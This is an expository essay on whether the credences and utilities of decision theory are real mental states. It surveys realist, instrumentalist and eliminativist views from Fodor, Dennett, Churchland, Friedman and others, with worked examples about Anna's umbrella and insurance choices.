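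In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, Lowet and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to an ordinary gamble than tilts and dots are. They found that cells in the striatum of mice encoded how variable a reward was, separately from its average size. When the researchers destroyed the area's dopamine inputs, the information about variability became disorganised but the information about the average survived. A distribution over rewards is still not quite a credence like Anna's in rain, because it combines how likely something is with how good it would be, and decision theory requires these to be separate quantities.

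In *Bayesian Brains without Probabilities*, Sanborn and Chater (2016) propose instead that the brain draws samples, without representing or calculating probabilities. To judge the chance of rain, Anna might bring to mind ten mornings like this one and notice that it rained on six. She would obey the laws of probability if she could draw unlimited samples, but she will make mistakes with only a few.

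In a later version of the theory, by Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), people also allow for having few samples by moving their answers towards one half. If k out of n samples favour an event, the estimate is

(k + β) / (n + 2β),

where β determines how far the answer moves. Let n be 10 and β be 1, and suppose that four of Anna's mornings had a light shower, two had a downpour and four were dry. Her estimates are about 0.42 for a shower, 0.25 for a downpour and 0.58 for rain. The first two add up to 0.67, so she breaks the additivity law. But her estimates for rain and no rain still add up to 1. A theorist who checked only that pair would think that her credences were in order.

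In *Measuring the Crowd Within*, Vul and Pashler (2008) asked 428 people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked them to guess again, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess, which shouldn't happen if the first guess used everything she knew. Averaging in an immediate second guess gave about a tenth of the benefit of averaging in another person's guess, and waiting three weeks gave about a third. We would expect this if each guess draws on a few samples. It would also happen if people remembered different facts on different days, so the result supports sampling without ruling out a stored distribution that people read inaccurately.

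Even if people do sample, they may still have probabilities. The philosopher Thomas Icard argues in *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity* (2016) that a person's credence could be her tendency to produce one kind of sample rather than another. If Anna's memory is disposed to produce a rainy morning six times out of ten, then 0.6 measures a real disposition of hers, even if no cell in her brain encodes that number.

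### Realism about Bayesian models

Philosophers disagree about what the success of such models would show. In *Bayes in the Brain* (2012), Colombo and Seriès defend instrumentalism, the view that Bayesian models are tools for organising and predicting what people do. They discuss experiments in which people judge an object by sight and touch, and rely more on touch as the image gets less clear. People's judgements are close to what the Bayesian formula predicts. But a brain could produce these judgements by another process, such as a learned habit of trusting touch when an image is blurred. Colombo and Seriès think we should draw conclusions about the brain only when we know the mechanism.

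Michael Rescorla replies in *A Realist Perspective on Bayesian Cognitive Science* that the models explain perception because they are approximately true. He argues that perceptual systems really have something like credences, which change roughly as Bayes's rule requires. One of his examples is the assumption that light comes from above, which people use to tell bumps from hollows in shaded pictures. Experimenters let people touch shapes whose shading fitted a light source in a slightly different direction. Afterwards the people saw shaded pictures differently, and the change carried over to a different task. A realist explains both effects by a single change in the probabilities that the visual system assigns to directions of light. An instrumentalist can describe both effects by changing one number in the model, but has no explanation of why that works for both.

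The transfer to a new task is good evidence for a shared inner state, because we wouldn't expect it if people had a separate habit for each task. It is weaker evidence that the state has the detailed structure of a probability function, since a single stored direction of light could also transfer. Rescorla doesn't claim to know how the brain realises these states, and a tendency to sample would be compatible with his view. The experiments on striped patterns and reward variability came after Colombo and Seriès's paper, and supply some of the evidence about mechanisms that they wanted. But those experiments were on monkeys and mice, and all the evidence here concerns processes that people aren't aware of, so a realist about perception could still be an instrumentalist about Anna's credence that it will rain on Thursday.

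### If the signals were missing

Suppose neuroscientists understood Anna's brain completely and found nothing that met the structure standard for utilities or credences. A realist about utilities and credences would have to say that the attributions were false, however well they had predicted her behaviour, because no such quantities had moved her to take the umbrella. The realist could put off this conclusion by supposing that the quantities were spread across many connections or consisted in tendencies, since realism doesn't require anything as definite as the inner sentences Fodor expected to find. But a realist who accepted any arrangement that produced the right choices as utilities and credences would have become a constructivist.

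A constructivist would say that the discovery did not undermine the attributions, because they describe a pattern in Anna's preferences, which would be the same before and after the scan. Dennett could agree, since he always allowed that the brain might contain no matching pattern. He would object only if her brain turned out to work from a stored list of responses, like Block's machine, because he thinks nothing the size of a brain could work that way.

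We can rely on the constructivist's answer only for the choices she has already described. If the third action stopped being available to the program with the tendencies 0, 0, 1 and 0, the program would choose at random among the other three until it had learned again. A system that had stored values would switch at once to the fourth action, which also produces 3 drops. The utility function that fitted both systems perfectly before the change would now fit only the one with stored values. If Anna's brain worked like the program, the utility function we attributed to her would still describe her familiar choices, but we should expect it to fail when her circumstances changed.

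## Useful models and literal truth

A friend could predict what Anna carries each day by supposing that she believes the forecast and hates getting wet. He could be right nearly every morning of the year without having any view about her brain. Philosophers disagree about whether he should also believe that his description of her is literally true. Some think her beliefs are physical structures in her head, and others think she has no beliefs at all. Nearly everyone in the dispute agrees, though, that attributing beliefs to people is a good way to predict what they will do.

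### How real are beliefs?

Fodor, the firmest realist, thought that a belief is a physical structure in the brain, something like a sentence in an inner language. If Anna believes that it will rain and wants to stay dry, her brain contains a sentence for each, and processes that respond to the form of these sentences make her reach for the umbrella. Dennett calls this "industrial-strength Realism". On his reading of Fodor, Anna's friends could learn nothing about reality from the pattern they notice unless her brain contained a clearer version of it. Fodor's view is a definite claim about brains, so neuroscientists could discover that it is false.

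Davidson also thought beliefs were real, but he didn't expect to find a separate structure for each one. He cautiously approved of treating a statement about someone's beliefs as an indirect measurement of how her brain and body dispose her to behave. On this view, Anna can expect rain without containing a sentence, just as the air can be at 20 degrees without containing a number. Dennett agrees, and is less of a realist than Davidson only because he thinks that two equally good interpretations, unlike two temperature scales, can lead to different predictions about what a person will do next, as happened with Ella's interpreters.

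Dennett calls his view "mild realism" and compares beliefs to centres of gravity. Two critics objected to this comparison for opposite reasons. Peter Smith argued that centres of gravity are useful fictions, since it is strictly false that the Earth and the Moon attract each other as two points. Fred Dretske argued that they are real, because the Earth pulls on every part of the Moon but the combined force acts through a point. Dennett replies to both that he is asking only whether such an abstract object is worth using in science, not whether it exists.

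Smith's second complaint is harder to answer. A physicist who treats the Moon as a point is using an approximation, and she could be more accurate by describing all the Moon's parts. But Dennett thinks that when we attribute beliefs to people, we capture something that a description of their particles misses. So the comparison shows that something abstract can be objective and useful, but Dennett needs his argument about patterns to show that it can be more than an approximation.

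Richard Rorty was further from realism. As Dennett presents him, he thought the pattern was only in the eyes of those who see it, and that no kind of realism could explain why folk psychology succeeds. Perhaps its users merely encourage one another to think it does. Dennett answers that astrologers also have an elaborate system and loyal followers, but nobody has become rich by betting on their patterns, only by selling them. This is a good answer to anyone who doubts that folk psychology predicts well, but it doesn't answer someone who accepts that it does and denies that "it works because it is true" explains more than "it works".

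Paul Churchland, an eliminativist, thinks that folk psychology is a false theory and that beliefs do not exist. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), he complained that folk psychology had hardly advanced since ancient Greece and could not explain sleep or mental illness. He expects neuroscientists to replace it, though he has also called it a marvellous intellectual achievement. Dennett thinks that this expectation is only a hunch. A theory of neurons would predict some of what folk psychology treats as noise, but it might take so much work to use that nobody would switch.

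Champagne (2013), in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, thinks this reply misses Churchland's point. Churchland wants a complete explanation, however long it takes. Suppose someone sends a text message giving the position of every particle in Anna's body. In principle we could work out from it that she is sitting in the kitchen, but a message saying only that she is in the kitchen would not tell us where the particles are. A short description saves time by leaving things out, so it can't be complete.

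Champagne still sides with Dennett, because no science meets Churchland's standard. Astronomers use Newton's laws instead of listing every position of every planet, and those laws are short because they omit most of the detail. So leaving things out isn't a fault in itself, but a compact theory that predicts well can still be wrong about what exists. Ptolemy predicted the positions of the planets quite accurately from a system of circles centred near the Earth, but the planets don't move on those circles.

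In *Mind as Metaphor* (2023), the philosopher Adam Toon defends mental fictionalism, the view that talk about beliefs is a useful fiction. People use notes, maps and pictures to guide what they do. When we say that Anna believes it will rain, we speak as if she carried something like a note inside her. She contains no such note, but we can still use the metaphor to predict how she is likely to behave. Toon can therefore agree with Churchland that beliefs don't literally exist, and still see no reason to stop attributing them to people.

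### Economists and the billiard player

Economists have had a similar dispute. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Milton Friedman imagined predicting an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that the player measures the angles by eye, knows the formulas for the balls' paths and does the calculations instantly. Nobody thinks the player does this, but we trust the predictions because he would not be an expert unless he could somehow make much the same shots. Friedman concluded that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic.

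Friedman's argument depends on some process having made people or firms good at what they do. Billiard players practise, and businesses that lose money eventually close, so the experts and firms that remain will tend to act as if they had calculated the best action. Someone choosing a pension for the first time has had no such practice, so we can't assume that she will choose as if she had calculated the best option.

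Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer went further in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, divide their position into three claims:

- Economists should test their theories only against people's choices.
- A theory means no more than what it implies about choices, so two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory.
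- A theory should represent choices, ideally by describing people as maximising something.

Suppose a man leaves his office to buy a cappuccino. We would ordinarily say he wanted coffee and believed that the café had some and his office didn't. On Gul and Pesendorfer's view, an economist who says this is only redescribing his choices. Dietrich and List think she is describing mental states that, like electrons, are real even though we can't observe them directly.

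They answer the first claim by pointing out that scientists keep finding new kinds of evidence. The Higgs boson was purely theoretical until physicists detected it indirectly. Economists could likewise use what people say, or measurements of their bodies and brains. In response to the second claim, they argue that a theory can be about much more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots and pans to learn how people lived. Something may also exist even if nobody can observe it.

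The archaeologists' case shows that a theory can go beyond its evidence, but not that decision theory does. We already know that pots had owners, whereas economists disagree about whether there is anything behind a pattern of choices. A better example is Mr Smith, who was offered bets on his wife's operation. Two descriptions of him can imply the same bets but differ about how likely he thinks she is to survive, and asking him gives us some evidence about which is right. Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that his opinion is a matter for psychologists. But that reply would only divide the work between economists and psychologists, and would give no reason to think that he has no opinion.

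Dietrich and List agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists shouldn't replace decision theory with neuroscience. They think of the mind as a higher level of description than the brain, so they can hold that preferences are real without expecting to find each one in a particular place in the brain. This makes them much closer to Davidson than to Fodor.

Ross (2020), in the book review *Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde, The Mind Under the Axioms*, uses two terms that help separate these positions. A model is "homeomorphic" if its structure matches the mental processes that produced the data, and "paramorphic" if it doesn't. The model that treats a billiard player as calculating each shot is paramorphic. Gul and Pesendorfer think the axioms of decision theory can only ever be paramorphic. Ross says this position depends on a ban on treating preferences as anything more than summaries of observed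 choices. He wants experimenters to stay close to the observed choices but not accept the ban, so that they can find out case by case which parts of a model match a mental process.

### Why attributions succeed

The main argument against treating attributions as merely useful is that their success would be a coincidence. If Anna's friend correctly predicts what she carries, buys and bets on, something about her must make his predictions correct. Dennett himself uses this argument against Rorty, with the example of a sailor off the coast of Maine who does better with an up-to-date nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas because the chart accurately represents the coast and its hazards.

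A realist can therefore ask why Dennett stops at mild realism. The chart also suggests an answer. Its lines joining places of equal depth don't exist on the seabed, but the depths it shows are right. The sailor's success is evidence for what she relied on, which was the depths. Anna's friend relied on how she would act in various conditions, so his success is evidence that she is disposed to act in those ways. It isn't yet evidence that she has a separate inner state for each belief he attributes to her.

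The realist may still object that depths can sink ships, while a pattern in Anna's behaviour can't cause that behaviour. Dennett answered with the example of a "Free Lunch" sign, which draws a bigger crowd where more people can read it. He thinks anyone who finds such a predictive pattern has already found a causal power.

Prediction alone is too weak a test. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but we can't cause a storm by moving the needle. Dennett adds that we must be able to test for the difference by changing things, and the sign passes this test, since translating it would change the crowd. But we only change the sign directly, and we infer the belief. It would be harder to maintain that the sign simply causes the crowd if a waiter shouting the offer and a text message from a friend had the same effect, and if the crowd left on hearing that the sign was a year old. These events look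 and sound different, and their effects are easiest to explain by what they lead people to believe.

Utilities are harder to test in this way, because a utility that we read off a choice can't also explain that choice, so we need to estimate it from something else. Suppose somebody gives Anna a waterproof coat, and her choices among gambles then imply that being caught in the rain has a utility of 3 instead of 0. With a credence of 0.6 in rain, leaving the umbrella at home now scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.8, and taking it still scores 5, so we should predict that she will leave it. If she does, changing what she wants has changed her choice as the theory implies.

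Dennett's reply therefore succeeds when we have independent evidence for an attribution and can change what it describes, but it still doesn't explain the mechanism.

### What a user may claim

Suppose a researcher estimates Anna's credences and utilities from some of her choices and finds that the estimates predict most of her other choices. The table shows what the researcher may conclude on each view.

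| View | What she may claim | What she may not claim on this evidence alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fodor | Anna probably has inner states that cause these choices | Neuroscientists will find them in a particular form or place |
| Davidson, Dietrich and List | Anna has roughly these beliefs and preferences | The numbers are more than a choice of scale |
| Dennett | Anna's choices contain a real pattern | No other attribution is as good, or her brain contains a matching pattern |
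| Rorty | The model is useful to people who want to predict Anna | It is useful because it matches reality |
| Churchland | The model is the best available for now | Credences and utilities exist |
| Toon | Anna behaves as if she had these states | She literally has them |
| Friedman | The model should predict similar choices | Anna does the calculations |
| Gul and Pesendorfer | The model represents Anna's choices | Anything about her mind |

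A modeller doesn't have to take the same view of credences and utilities for every purpose. According to Dietrich and List, the philosopher Samir Okasha thinks we should treat them as mental states when we use decision theory to explain choices, but as descriptions of behaviour when we use it to say how people should choose.

### New circumstances and altered brains

People who hold any of these views could make the same prediction about Anna on an ordinary morning, but they have different grounds for predicting what she will do when something changes.

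*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a forum essay, describes a robot that scans its surroundings with a camera and fires a laser wherever the image contains enough blue. Anyone watching would conclude that it destroys blue objects, and might say that it wants to. If someone fits the camera with a filter that makes yellow things look blue, the robot starts firing at yellow things. A person who wanted to destroy blue things might also fire at yellow things by mistake, but she would try to remove the filter once she knew about it. Nothing in the robot's program would make it do that. Attributing the desire to the robot predicted its behaviour until the filter was fitted, and only someone who knew the program could have said in advance how the prediction would fail.

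*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, another forum essay, makes a similar point with a computer submerged in liquid helium, whose behaviour we can't predict from its design. The essay defends Dennett's view, but concludes that knowing how a system works is the best guide to what it will do in new conditions. A realist who has found stored values in someone's brain can predict that the person will adapt when an option disappears, but if she has only assumed the values are there, her prediction is no better supported than Dennett's.

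We can check whether a model's estimates stay the same over time without knowing the mechanism. In their edited volume *Models of Risk Preferences*, Harrison and Ross (2023) describe a study by Lau, Yoo and Zhao that did this with data from experiments that tested the same people more than once. None of the features by which cumulative prospect theory explains people's caution about gambles appeared to be stable, but expected utility theory's estimates from the same data were stable. So even if prospect theory had described the first session better, that would not have been enough reason to use its estimates for the next one.

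The views differ most about what would happen if someone intervened on the brain. If Fodor is right and a surgeon could erase the structure that constitutes Anna's belief that it will rain, that single change would make her leave her umbrella at home, hang out her washing and stop betting on rain. Dennett can accept that outcome, but his view gives no reason to expect it, because the belief might depend on connections that also serve many other beliefs. Gul and Pesendorfer's theory makes no prediction about the surgery, though they could study her choices afterwards.

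Ross reports that Bourgeois-Gironde's laboratory is testing whether patients who have lost their emotional connection to past rewards are more likely to obey expected utility theory in Allais's problems when the stakes are small. If they are, it would be a mistake to assume that the people who fit the optimiser model best have its utilities and credences working undisturbed inside them. The patients' disorder might have improved the fit by removing something that healthy people use when they choose.

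### Judging what is good for someone

Most economists want to judge whether a policy benefits people by those people's own preferences, not an adviser's. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, asks whether they can still do this when people's choices are unstable and depend on context. Two assumptions usually connect choices to welfare. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) observes that economists and philosophers often suppose that they can reliably infer preferences from choices, and often rely on the theory that a person's welfare consists in satisfying her preferences.

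In *Behavioral Welfare Economics and the Quantitative Intentional Stance*, Harrison and Ross (2023) reject the idea that every choice shows what a person wants, and apply Dennett's intentional stance quantitatively. An economist first estimates a person's beliefs and attitudes to risk, using the best model the evidence allows. She then uses those estimates to work out what the person should choose in another situation, and compares this with the person's actual choice. She counts the choice as a welfare gain if the two match and a loss if they don't. In an early application, Harrison and Ng asked people to choose between lotteries and used the results to evaluate the same people's insurance decisions.

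Suppose Anna has £100 and a 10 per cent chance of losing £64 of it, and that her utility for a sum of money is its square root in pounds. Without insurance, her expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6, which is the utility of having £92.16 for certain. Insurance for £7 would leave her with £93 whatever happens, so buying it is worth 84p to her. But suppose a rank-dependent model fits her lottery choices better, and gives her 90 per cent chance of the better outcome a weight of only 0.8. If we keep the same utilities for simplicity, the value of going uninsured is 6 + 0.8 × (10 − 6) = 9.2, which is the utility of £84.64.

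| Price of insurance | Benefit of buying: expected utility | Benefit of buying: rank-dependent utility |
|---|---|---|
| £7 | £0.84 | £8.36 |
| £10 | −£2.16 | £5.36 |

If Anna bought at £10, an economist using the first model would say she had made a mistake, and one using the second would say she had chosen well. Harrison and Ross report simulations by Brian Monroe in which the choice of model affected the results, though it mostly changed the size of a gain or loss and less often turned a gain into a loss or a loss into a gain.

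Dennett's view suits this method because it lets the economist call a choice mistaken without looking for a true preference in Anna's brain. Her preference is a pattern across many choices, and a mistake is a choice that doesn't fit the pattern. But Dennett accepts that two good interpreters may disagree about which parts of a person's behaviour are noise. If Anna refuses insurance because she finds the insurer's advertisements offensive, an economist using a model based on lotteries will count her refusal as an error. Harrison and Ross claim that once an economist has applied their method rigorously, there is nothing more anyone could know that is relevant to the choice, apart from wider effects on the economy. That seems too strong, since Anna could tell us that the advertisements offended her.

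In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden raise a broader objection to theories that correct people's choices. They argue that many of these theories describe a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. The theories use the shell to explain mistakes, but they don't explain how the inner agent came to be rational. Suppose someone in a cafeteria takes cake when the cake comes first in the line and fruit when the fruit does. She may have no settled preference that would determine her choice if the order had no effect on her.

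Harrison and Ross can reply that they don't need an inner agent, because they are describing a pattern in what the person does. This answers the objection about psychology, but makes it harder to explain why the pattern should take priority over a choice that doesn't fit it. A realist can say that Anna wanted one thing and did another, while a mild realist can say only that her choice was unlike most of her others. But people sometimes have good reasons for unusual choices.

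Part of the difficulty is the word "welfare", which Harrison and Ross use in a technical sense. They criticise economists who confuse this sense with well-being more broadly. *Neo-Samuelsonian Methodology, Normative Economics, and the Quantitative Intentional Stance* (2021) adds that economists should aim to inform public and corporate policy, not personal decisions. An economist may therefore say that a kind of insurance costs people more than it is worth to them, judging by their estimated preferences, but she would need a further argument to tell Anna that her life would go better without it.

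### Believing our own reports

*Grokking the Intentional Stance* argues that even Anna doesn't know directly what she believes and wants. It suggests that some parts of the mind observe other parts and interpret them as having beliefs and goals, much as we interpret other people. A person's sense of what she wants might come from one part of her brain using signals from another part to model her as an agent. The essay presents this as a plausible account of the brain but gives no experimental evidence for it.

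Even if this account is right, beliefs and goals could still be real. A doctor who infers her own blood pressure from a gauge still has a blood pressure. But the account implies that our reports of our beliefs and goals can be wrong. Suppose Anna says she takes her umbrella because she expects rain, but she actually takes it whenever she sees it by the door. She might sincerely give the wrong explanation, having inferred it from the same evidence her neighbours have. We could test her explanation by moving the umbrella to a cupboard on a wet day and seeing whether she still takes it.

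Some people draw the stronger conclusion that nobody really has goals, and that it is only convenient to talk as if we did. This is a problem for anyone who argues for it, because it implies that they don't really have the goals they seem to have, such as finding out the truth about the mind and persuading us of it. Presumably it also implies that they don't really believe they have found the truth.

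Churchland thought that this kind of objection assumed what it set out to prove. He compared it to telling someone who denies that there is a "vital spirit" that he must be wrong, because without one he would be dead and couldn't argue. If the eliminativist is right, some other account of making claims will replace the one based on belief. The comparison shows that eliminativism doesn't plainly contradict itself. But biologists could explain what it is to be alive without mentioning a vital spirit, and nobody has yet given a comparable account of making a claim or having a reason for it. Toon faces a related question, because pretending normally involves knowing that something is false and intending to act as if it were true.

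Dennett avoids the problem because he thinks the person arguing is an intentional system like anyone else and her goals belong to a real pattern. Her reports about her goals can then be good evidence without being conclusive.

Suppose Anna says she wants to finish her novel but hasn't opened the file for two years. Gul and Pesendorfer would set her statement aside and look at how she spends her evenings. Dietrich and List would count it as evidence of a preference that something is stopping her from acting on. For Dennett, it is part of the behaviour an interpreter has to make sense of, and there may be no further fact about whether she really wants to finish. Unlike a neighbour's private guess, her statement can also change what she does. If she has told her friends that she is a novelist, she may start writing again to avoid disappointing them, and her statement will then predict her behaviour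 better than it did when she made it.
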